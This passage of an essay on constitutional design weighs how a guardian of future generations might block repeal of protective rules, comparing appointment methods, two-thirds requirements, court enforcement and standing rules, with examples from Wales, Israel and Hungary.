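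Opponents could leave the post empty, as the Knesset did, without abolishing the office. The drafters of the constitution would have to decide whether parliament can lift the ban while there is no guardian. If it can, a majority that wants repeal will not appoint one. If it can't, the majority has to appoint somebody, but it can choose a person who has already promised to consent.

The strength of the veto depends on how the guardian is appointed. If an ordinary majority appoints the guardian for seven years, as in Wales, a majority that wants repeal and keeps winning elections has to wait at most seven years before it can choose a guardian who agrees with it. The veto then only delays repeal, for a period that depends on when the last guardian was appointed. Ekeli's delay until after the next election would have a similar effect without giving one official so much power, and voters would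 know when it would end.

Requiring two-thirds of parliament to approve the guardian would make the veto last longer but also make deadlock more likely. Just over a third of members could refuse to approve anyone but the sitting guardian. If she stayed in office until parliament agreed on a successor, she might go on blocking repeal for decades.

The forest case suggests a different design, in which the constitution contains the rule, a court enforces it and the guardian brings cases. Such a guardian can't overrule parliament, so politicians have less reason to get rid of her. If they do anyway, the rule survives, and others can still go to court if the constitution allows it. Hungary's list of who can apply to the court is too short for this, because most of the people on it owe their positions to the governing majority. Its most useful provision lets a quarter of the members of parliament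 apply, since the opposition can often reach that number. If the list had included the guardian, Bándi could have applied without going through his Commissioner. Adding citizens' groups would allow cases to be brought even if the guardian didn't want to act.

This design gives the final decision to judges, so its safety depends on their independence. A majority that can't change the rule may still be able to change who sits on the court, by lowering the retirement age or waiting for vacancies. If several institutions share the protection, a hostile majority has to capture more than one of them, which takes time and attracts attention. In Hungary in July 2026, however, a single vote changed both the presidency and the court.
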